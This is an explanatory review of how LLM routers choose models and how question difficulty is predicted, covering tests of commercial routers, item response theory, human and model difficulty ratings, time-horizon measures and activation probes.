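Wang and colleagues call the first pattern difficulty blindness. The highest gamma was +0.18, meaning the harder prompt went to the more capable model in 59% of the pairs that count. Some of the ability scores are estimates, but no router's gamma exceeds +0.27 even under the ordering of models most favourable to it. The result is unsurprising for OpenRouter, which picks the models its users have called most often for similar tasks in the past seven days rather than predicting whether a model will succeed on a particular prompt.

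The second pattern, length reversal, appeared in five settings, where prompts with short answers tended to go to the more expensive models. Prompts that needed longer answers tended to be harder (γ = +0.52), so a router that responded to difficulty should have sent those to stronger models. The reversal was largest for Not Diamond's quality setting, with a gamma of −0.25 between answer length and the average cost of the chosen model. Nadir tended to send prompts with long answers to the more expensive models, with gammas of +0.71 and +0.63.

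The third is semantic matching, or routing by where a prompt comes from. Wang and colleagues measured it with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 if a prompt's source doesn't help predict the router's choice and 1 if the source fully determines it. A router that sent every maths problem to one model and every trivia question to another would score 1. The routers scored between 0.36 and 0.79, except for Orca, which spread each source's prompts over dozens of models and scored −0.01. Because sources differ in difficulty, even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty would score 0.19 to 0.31.

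Within each source, the average gamma between difficulty and the chosen model's ability ranged from −0.12 to +0.21, and in most settings it was indistinguishable from zero. The commercial routers therefore seem to share the academic routers' weakness of not reliably sending harder prompts to more capable models.

The fourth pattern is a poor choice of models. Orca sent the 800 prompts to 96 different models, most of which cost more than better alternatives. Nadir offered only four models, all of them Claude, and its cheaper tiers used two that were poor value. Nadir's poor selection is partly a result of the test, because the researchers chose the models for each tier, a choice Nadir leaves to its customers.

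### Why the usual objective rewards these patterns

Developers and researchers usually judge a router by its accuracy and its cost. A router is efficient if no alternative is at least as accurate for less money, or more accurate for the same money. Wang and colleagues argue that aiming for this kind of efficiency encourages the first three patterns, even in a router whose predictions are perfect.

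Suppose a router can send a limited number of prompts to a strong model of ability θ₁, and must send the rest to a cheap model of ability θ₂. Under the Rasch model, escalating a prompt of difficulty b raises the chance of success by

σ(θ₁ − b) − σ(θ₂ − b).

As b increases, both terms fall, and the gain peaks at the point where they fall equally fast. The curve σ is steepest at 0 and equally steep at equal distances on either side, so the peak is where θ₁ − b = −(θ₂ − b). This gives b = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of 2 and 0, the chances are:

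| Difficulty | Cheap model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.04 |

Escalating the hardest prompt to the stronger model gains no more than escalating the easiest, because both models will probably fail the hardest one. A router that escalated the hardest prompts first would waste most of its budget, even if its predictor ranked these five prompts perfectly by difficulty. Routing requires a prediction of where the two models will differ, which a difficulty ranking doesn't provide.

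The test data show the same thing. Wang and colleagues sorted their prompts by difficulty and escalated one fifth of them at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Accuracy was 6.3 points (± 3.0) higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest. Escalating the second-hardest fifth was also clearly better in three of the four other datasets they tried, all except RouterBench.

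Length matters because every answer counts equally towards accuracy, but longer answers cost more. If escalating either of two prompts adds 20 points to its chance of success, but costs one cent for the first and ten cents for the second, the same budget produces ten times as much improvement on prompts like the first. In the researchers' data, escalating the fifth of prompts with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy, only 1.6 points less than escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.

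Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking". The label is debatable, because a company that pays by the word and values every correct answer equally should want its router to do this. The behavior becomes a problem if long tasks, such as building a spreadsheet, are worth more to users than short trivia questions, because an average over benchmark prompts does not reflect that difference.

Routing by source benefits from the same effect, because some benchmarks have much shorter answers than others. When the researchers used actual costs, a router that assigned one model to each source beat random routing at the two lowest budgets. When they charged every answer at its model's average cost, the router only tied with random routing or lost to it. A prompt's source is also much easier to recognise than its difficulty.

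### Prompts that every model fails

Wang and colleagues argue that the hardest prompts should go to the stronger model even if both models fail. Under the usual objective, there is no reason to pay for the expensive model if no model can solve the prompt. But they argue that users would prefer the more capable model to make the attempt, and would turn to it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They present this as a judgement about what users want and treat it as optional.

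Sending a prompt that all 26 models failed to a stronger model may still be reasonable. Benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, but a stronger model's failed attempt at a report or a program may be more useful than a weaker model's. A model that failed the prompt once might also succeed on another try. But the user or the company has to pay for the attempt, and an honest "I don't know" could be more useful than an expensive wrong answer. A survey or an experiment could test whether users agree with the researchers.

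The judgement shapes their proposed method for scoring routers. It counts a prompt as hard if at least half of the models fail it, which covers 26.2% of the test set. It rewards a high rate of escalation on hard prompts, whatever the result. It rewards accuracy and low cost on the other prompts, using the model's average cost as the cost of each answer. A router that escalates hard prompts will do well on the first measure by definition, so a good score there is not evidence that escalation helped.

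### Whether models specialise

Large sets of models make sense if models have different strengths. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do by adding a term to the Rasch model for the match between a model's strengths and a prompt's features, each described by up to eight numbers. They scored both versions with the usual training penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true outcome. The average penalty fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, each with an error of about 0.02, which is like raising the typical p from 76% to 79%. The test also favored the added term, because they estimated a prompt's features from how the other models had done on it, information no real router would have in advance.

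General-purpose models from 2026 therefore seem to differ mainly in overall ability. But the method can only detect strengths that form a pattern across many prompts and models, so it would miss a model's odd failure on a single question, such as the car wash one. Older models seem to have been more specialised, because routing by source beat routing by difficulty on SPROUT.

If models differ mainly in ability, a router needs very few of them. Given each prompt's exact difficulty, a router using the best pair of models was never more than one point less accurate than one using the best set of any size. In the pair used for the baseline, Gemini 3.7 Flash costs 96% less than Opus 5 and is only 1.6 points less accurate, which leaves little for a router to gain.

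### A router built to follow difficulty

Wang and colleagues also built their own router. It uses a design from earlier work to estimate a prompt's difficulty from the internal state of another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, after that model has read the prompt. The router sends prompts above a chosen difficulty to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. To test it on unfamiliar material, they trained it on seven of the eight categories and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each category.

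The router's choices tracked difficulty more closely than those of the commercial routers, with a gamma between +0.20 and +0.40, but it was no more accurate than random routing. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the router and a random choice between the same two models. It shows the same difference for a router that is given each prompt's exact difficulty and escalates the hardest prompts first. In the last two columns, the much weaker gpt-oss-20b replaces Gemini 3.7 Flash.

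| Cost per 1,000 prompts | Own router, Gemini and Opus | Perfect difficulty, Gemini and Opus | Own router, gpt-oss and Opus | Perfect difficulty, gpt-oss and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| $20 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| $40 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −6.4 |

Good routing can gain far more with the weaker cheap model, but routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worse than chance. The hardest prompts have the longest answers, so the budget covers few of them, and Opus 5 often fails them anyway. The escalation formula predicts the problem caused by Opus 5's failures.

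The router did better by the researchers' own scoring method. It escalated hard prompts more often than random routing did. The difference was clear when the router had trained on all eight categories, but mostly within the margin of error on unfamiliar categories.

On unfamiliar categories, the gamma between estimated and true difficulty dropped from 0.59 to 0.12 over the whole test set, but only from 0.39 to 0.28 within sources. The predictor had apparently relied on the average difficulty of each source.

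Ten times as much training data did not improve the estimates within unfamiliar sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that the estimates are limited by how much a prompt reveals about its difficulty. That is plausible, but the full training set has only 2,508 prompts, so the experiment tested only a narrow range of small training sets. A different predictor might also extract more information from the same prompts.

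### Two earlier comparisons

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenRouter's automatic router with an older set of models. It reports that the router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, the best single model in the study. GPT-5's average includes a tool-use benchmark that the router could not run. On the nine benchmarks that both completed, the router scored 49.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

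A random choice among the researchers' 13 models scored 55.0% on the same nine benchmarks, at about half the router's cost. OpenRouter's router chose from its own, larger set of models, so its result depends on the quality of those models as well as the quality of its choices. But that set included GPT-5, the best single model, so the router could have matched GPT-5's score by always choosing it. Some academic routers, trained on other prompts from the same benchmarks, beat GPT-5 by up to 4%.

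Azure's router did better in *RouterArena* by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), which ranked 12 routers on 8,400 prompts using a combination of accuracy, cost and several other measures. Azure came first, GPT-5 seventh and Not Diamond last. The researchers called a prompt hard if at most 4 of 42 models answered it correctly, and easy if at least 20 did. The table includes MIRT-BERT, an academic router, for comparison.

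| Router | Cost per 1,000 prompts | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $14.02 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% |
| Azure | $0.54 | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% |
| Not Diamond | $9.34 | 68.0% | 92.5% | 61.9% | 15.1% |
| MIRT-BERT | $0.15 | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% |

Azure was as accurate as Not Diamond at about a seventeenth of the cost. Hard prompts cost 3.5 times as much as easy ones with Azure, and 2.4 times as much with Not Diamond. The routers may have detected difficulty, or the hard prompts may have received longer answers, which would raise the cost even with a single model.

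The GPT-5 row probably describes one model rather than ChatGPT's router. *RouterArena* also lists GPT-5 as a single model with the same accuracy, and the row's average price per token equals GPT-5's list price.

### Wording that changes the choice

A router that responds to difficulty should choose the same model when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. *RouterArena* tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite 420 prompts with paraphrases, synonyms, changed grammar or typing errors. Azure and Not Diamond were among the less consistent of the 11 routers ranked. The rewriting was deliberately extreme, so ordinary typing errors would probably change fewer choices.

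In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested the influence of topic more directly. They took prompts about writing, role-play and science that routers had sent to a weak model, and inserted words related to maths or coding. On average, the routers then sent 98% of these prompts to the strong model. The inserted words did not make the tasks harder, so the routers were evidently reacting to vocabulary.

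That result comes from open-source routers trained on people's preferences between answers, and it may not hold for commercial products. Kassem and colleagues gave two Amazon routers a different test, using very easy problems. The open-source routers sent 98% to 100% of one-step arithmetic problems to the strong model, and Amazon's sent 64% and 70%. The difference was much larger on easy programming problems, where the open-source routers sent at least 99.8% to the strong model and Amazon's sent 7% and 24%. The commercial routers therefore relied less on the crude rule that all maths and code is hard, although they still sent most of the simple arithmetic to a strong model.

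### Automatic model choice in ChatGPT

OpenAI built the best-known commercial router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the news summary *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% within four months.

OpenAI then withdrew the router for most users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025, in which the company said it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they chose a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, kept the router.

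The news summary says the router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because many preferred a quick answer to a better one. Gizmodo emphasises the cost of reasoning models. Neither reason implies that the router was bad at predicting which prompts needed more reasoning. Even an accurate router will annoy users if they don't want to wait for answers from the slower models it selects.

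OpenAI has since moved away from automatic model choice for some users but toward it for agents. An OpenAI help page lists a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both the default for Free and Go users and the model behind their "Think" option, so these users can choose only whether to ask for more reasoning. In November 2026, the company announced automatic model choice for ChatGPT Dots, its always-on AI agents. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots will pick among models that include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and can use more than one on the same task. An agent that can change models partway through a task can base the decision on how the work is going as well as on the prompt.

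## Difficulty ratings from people, judges and populations of models

A difficulty rating describes how hard a question is without reference to the model that will answer it. The rating can come from the results of people who answered the question in an exam, from a judge who reads it, or from the results of many other models. The same rating can be used for every model, including models released later, whereas a classifier trained on success labels needs new labels for each model. Forecasting a given model's success still requires combining the rating with a measure of that model's ability.

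### Fitting abilities and difficulties to a table of answers

The Rasch model belongs to a branch of educational testing called item response theory. This invented table shows the result of fitting it to three models' answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.29 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
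| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.29 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | |
| Fitted difficulty | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | | |

A computer starts from guesses for the seven numbers, calculates each model's chance of answering each question correctly, and adjusts the numbers until the answers in the table are as probable as possible. At that point, the expected total equals the actual total in every row and column. Model A, for example, has a chance of σ(1.29 + 0.87), about 90%, on each of the first two questions and σ(1.29 − 0.87), about 60%, on each of the others, which adds up to three correct answers. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary, and here it is set so that the difficulties average zero.

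The fit depends only on the totals. Questions 3 and 4 get the same difficulty because only one model solved each, even though the strongest model solved one and the middle model solved the other. If every model answers a question correctly, the best-fitting difficulty is infinitely low. Real fits therefore use many more models and often an extra assumption that keeps the estimates within a reasonable range.

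A common extension gives each question a second number, its discrimination a, so that the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). *The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026) fitted this version to a maths test and found discriminations from 0.28 to 1.83. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success at any discrimination. A student whose ability is 2 units higher has a 64% chance at the lowest discrimination found and a 97% chance at the highest.

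Researchers can't place a new question on the difficulty scale until someone has answered it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution from the 1970s, the linear logistic test model, which treats difficulty as a weighted sum of a question's demands, such as the need for a certain skill. Researchers estimate the weights from answered questions and then apply them to new ones. This only works if someone can describe the demands well. Later researchers have tried to predict difficulty directly from a question's text.

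### Predicting the difficulty of exam questions

Exam boards usually measure the difficulty of new questions by including them, unscored, in live exams. This is slow and risks leaking the questions, so predicting difficulty from the text would be valuable. In 2024, 17 teams competed to make such predictions at the BEA workshop on educational technology (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024, *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*). They received 466 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), with difficulties based on the share of students who had answered correctly, and had to predict the difficulties of 201 more. At least about 300 students had answered each question, so the difficulty values had little noise.

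The best entry had a root mean squared error of 0.299. Guessing the average difficulty every time gave 0.311, so the best entry reduced the mean squared error by only about 8%. The constant guess ranked 16th of 43.

A larger training set would probably not have helped much. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) cite earlier work that used 12,038 questions from the same exam, where predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with true difficulty. They suspect that the way the questions are written makes difficulty hard to predict. The exam's guidelines forbid needless detail, misleading information and correct answers that are longer than the others, which removes many of the clues a text classifier could use.

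The teams did much better at predicting how long students would spend on each question. The best entry had a typical error of 23.9 seconds, compared with 31.7 seconds for guessing the same time for every question, which is a 43% reduction in squared error.

Xiong and colleagues returned to the same questions with newer methods, asking six open models which of two questions would be harder for the exam's candidates. They presented each pair in both orders and included each question in at least 40 comparisons. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge calls question i harder than question j is σ(dᵢ − dⱼ). This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the model. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question 64% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the two were furthest apart in difficulty.

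They also had 13 models answer the questions and recorded measures such as the probability each gave to the correct option. The table shows how well different predictors ranked unseen questions from the USMLE and from PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Information used | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
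| Simple features, such as length and number of options | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Simple features and comparisons by a judge | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Simple features and models' answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| One direct rating by Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The 2024 winner scored 0.25 on the USMLE questions. The new method's typical error was 0.280, so it removed about 19% of the squared error instead of 8%. Most of the variation in difficulty remains unexplained. Claude Opus 5 did about as well without seeing any questions with known difficulty. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) also found that models' uncertainty about the answer improves predictions from the text.

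Another approach to multiple-choice questions is to predict students' mistakes, because a tempting wrong option can make a question hard even when the calculation is simple. *Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* (2025) estimates how likely students are to choose each option, then derives the question's difficulty from those estimates. On two sets of maths questions, this reduced squared error by up to 28.3% compared with other methods.

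### Language models as raters

A model that can solve a question may still misjudge how hard people find it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams, with the correct answers provided. The average rank correlation with students' results was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The stronger models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and tended to underestimate difficulty.

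The researchers then asked each model to rate the questions' difficulty while playing a weak, an average and a strong student. Averaging these three ratings with the original one raised the mean correlation to 0.35, and GPT-5's to 0.47. Part of the gain may come from averaging four ratings, which reduces noise. No single role had a consistent effect, so the models were probably not imitating weak students faithfully.

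The researchers also treated the models as a population of students and fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties matched the real students' results even less closely than the models' ratings did. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested whether training a model on labelled questions predicts difficulty better than prompting one. They used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They scored agreement with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, penalising confusion of easy with hard more than confusion of neighbouring levels. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 and a small text encoder trained on about 1,000 of the questions scored 0.625, but with 217 test questions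 the difference could be due to chance. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1 under default settings and often underestimated difficulty.

Human experts can be poor at estimating question difficulty. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to predict what share of students would correctly answer each of 112 true/false questions about machine learning. The best professor's rank correlations with the actual shares were 0.21 and 0.24 on the two exams, compared with 0.28 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5. But Gemini's typical errors (0.19 and 0.17) and the professors' were both larger than the errors from always guessing the average (0.17 and 0.13).

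A regression trained on the uncertainty of nine models did much better, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.58. However, it was tested on only about a dozen questions per exam, so these figures are very imprecise.

La Hadi and colleagues found a more specific weakness. They compared ratings by four AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, with the results of 770 Indonesian undergraduates on 32 arithmetic questions. The rank correlations with fitted difficulty were between 0.52 and 0.70, higher than in most of the other studies. But the systems rated some fraction questions as very easy that most students got wrong. These are the five they underestimated most:

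| Question | Average rating (1–100) | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 12 | 34% |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 13 | 38% |
| 2⅗ + 1⅔ | 17 | 43% |
| ⅔ − ⅗ | 15 | 45% |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 13 | 55% |

A common wrong answer to 100 ÷ ½ was 50, which fits the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. On the second question, many students chose 19, the sum of the numerators, or 21, the sum of the denominators, although the answer is close to 2. La Hadi and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect when schools teach a topic rather than what students misunderstand. A judge could make the same mistake about a language model, for example by rating the car-wash question as easy.

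### Describing what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe, a method that replaces the single rating with a profile. A language model reads each question and rates it from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, using written descriptions and examples for each level. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as the amount of work. For example, one psychology test asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The model may rate this question 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

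The levels are meant to have a meaning that doesn't depend on which models exist. At level 3, for instance, it should take about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared these forests with random forests that used embeddings from GloVe, an old method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that took the question's text as input. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

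| Test questions | Demand profile | Fine-tuned Llama | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The profile was no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but its predictions worsened much less on unfamiliar ones. It was also better calibrated. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual success rates rose from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks, while the fine-tuned model's rose from 0.04 to 0.12. The embedding did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.398, so it tended to give higher scores to questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

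This is the best evidence so far that a careful reading of a question can predict success on unfamiliar material. Logical reasoning is much the same skill in a law exam as in a maths competition, even though the vocabulary is completely different. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe* web page, *Nature* has since published the work.

The advantage was smaller for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the profile's AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for the reasoning model o1, where the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so they would need even harder questions.

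Some of the profile's success may also come from fairly crude information. Six of its 19 numbers were enough for AUROCs of 0.811, 0.784 and 0.742, and one of those six is how hard the answer is to guess, which mostly separates multiple-choice questions from open ones. Because the data mix 20 benchmarks, a predictor also raises its AUROC by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. AUROCs within single benchmarks would show how much the profile reveals about individual questions.

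Once the questions have ratings, training a predictor for another model takes about four seconds, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune Llama as a text classifier. But each new question needs ratings on every scale before the system can make a forecast, which could cost more than letting a cheap model answer. The model that makes the ratings also limits their quality.

### Human working time as a difficulty scale

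For long tasks done by AI agents, such as fixing a program, a common measure of difficulty is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, uses it to express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

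where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of time as the difficulty. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model has an 88% chance on a half-hour task and a 12% chance on an eight-hour one.

Longer tasks should be harder if they have more steps that can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about putting ten simple additions into one question, which adds chances to make a mistake without making the arithmetic more demanding.

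Time can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Copying a long list takes hours but little skill, while the car-wash question takes seconds. A scale that runs from seconds to days can separate very short tasks from very long ones, but it gives nearly the same forecast for all tasks that take about an hour.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the relationship in the opposite direction, to estimate human time for tasks that no one has timed. It fits an item response model to the results of many AI models, then fits a straight line between the resulting difficulties and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. This could save the expense of having people do long tasks, but it cannot forecast success on a completely new task, because some models have to attempt the task before its difficulty can be estimated.

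For a new task, a system could instead estimate from the description how long a person would take, and use that estimate to predict success. The medical competition is somewhat encouraging, since text predicted time much better than it predicted difficulty. However, those questions took a minute or two, and longer questions take longer to read. The time needed to fix a program may depend on a fault that the description doesn't mention.

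### When one difficulty number is enough

A single difficulty number works if models that do better on some questions also do better on the rest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They used open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered directly or reasoned step by step, and in most cases also worked as agents that could keep notes in files.

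They compared the Rasch model with versions that give each model several abilities. In the version that fitted best overall, each model has two abilities and each problem has two difficulties, and the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

A weakness in one ability limits the chance of success however strong the other ability is. If both difficulties are 0, a model with abilities 1 and 1 has a 53% chance of success, but a model with abilities 3 and −1 has a 26% chance.

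The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes. It improved with model size and step-by-step reasoning. The second covers the whole space of possibilities, such as whether some state can ever be reached, and it barely improved with either. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states, its accuracy on one type of problem rose from 57% to 70%. The list raised the model's estimated second ability but not its first, which is good evidence that the two are different.

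The second ability improved predictions only modestly. On answers left out of the fit, the share predicted correctly rose from 84.7% to 86.1%, and the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 70% to 72%. In the study of commercial routers, adding a term for models' particular strengths produced a similarly small gain. A single ability score is therefore often enough to forecast average results, but it would hide the fact that larger models were not getting better at one kind of planning.

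The researchers also conclude that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, because a version that adds the abilities together barely improved on the Rasch model. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because their additive formula, σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), depends only on the sum of the abilities and is therefore the Rasch model with a redundant parameter. A fairer alternative would allow different weights for the two abilities on each problem. The study also used only one benchmark and no leading proprietary models, which might not have the same weakness.

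Even two or three difficulty numbers per question capture only patterns shared across models, so they can miss how one model differs from the rest. In the invented table, model B solved question 4 and failed question 3, but the fitted chance of success is 29% for both. If B's answers never vary, its true success rates are 100% on question 4 and 0% on question 3. Adding more models would make the two difficulty estimates more precise but wouldn't reveal this difference, because the new results provide no evidence about B itself.

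Zhou and colleagues point out that human populations are fairly stable, while each new generation of AI models can change the fitted difficulties. Their profiles avoid this problem because the ratings don't depend on other models' results, and each model's predictor learns only from that model's answers.

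## Predicting success from a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts success from a language model's internal activations instead of the prompt's text. A model processes the whole prompt through dozens of layers before it writes its first word, and the resulting activations may contain information about difficulty that an ordinary embedding lacks. Probes usually predict success better than text-only classifiers, especially on new kinds of factual questions. This advantage may not come from information about the model's own abilities, since another model's activations often work just as well or better.

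### How a probe works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates that list. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Researchers train a probe without changing the language model. They save the last token's activations at one layer for many prompts, then fit a classifier to predict the success labels, using the activations as input where a text-only classifier would use the text.

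The simplest kind of probe needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the activations over the questions that a model answered correctly, which gives μ₁, and over those it got wrong, which gives μ₀. The direction from failure to success is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new question with activations h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2.

The score is the distance of h from the midpoint μ, measured along the direction w. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages μ₁ = (4, 2) and μ₀ = (1, −2). Then w is (3, 4), with length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A question with activations (4, 1) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, which is on the success side. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability.

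Lugoloobi and colleagues instead train probes with logistic regression. Unlike a difference of means, this can give less weight to activations that vary for reasons unrelated to success. They use validation data to choose the layer and token position, trying every layer and several positions at the end of the prompt.

Probes need few labelled questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with as few as 160, and 2,560 worked as well as their full set of about 48,500. Their probes did poorly on the early layers, improved until around the middle of the network and then levelled off, as expected if the useful information takes some computation to extract.

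### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on trivia questions and tested them on five other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained text-only classifiers on the same trivia, using OpenAI embeddings. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
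| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text-only classifier predicted success on trivia better than the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, the largest. The probe did better for all six models on birth years, cities and sums, and for five of the six on medals. A text-only classifier can learn which trivia topics are hard, but this doesn't help it predict success on sums.

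The probe may be detecting something like how familiar the subject of a question is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" scored even lower than the ones they answered wrong. Familiarity predicts well whether a model can recall a birth year or a city's country, but not whether it can work through several steps of arithmetic.

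No method did well on GSM8K, but the activations may still contain information about word problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself, with other models, and got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.77. So the trivia probes probably failed because they had learned the wrong direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some probes rely on cues specific to one dataset.

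### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same activations, one to predict how hard a problem is for people and the other to predict the model's own success rate. They used problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition, and took the human difficulty of each problem from students' results.

The researchers compared the probes with two simple text-only predictors. One used only the number of words, and the other used word frequencies, giving more weight to words that few prompts contain. The table shows rank correlations. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort.

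| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, word frequencies | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, word frequencies | Own success rate, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
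| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Noise explains part of this for GPT-OSS-20B, because the researchers estimated its success rates from only five answers per problem. It also solved 84% of the problems at high effort, so many problems have success rates tied at or near 100%. But the gap is still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models, which gave 50 answers per problem.

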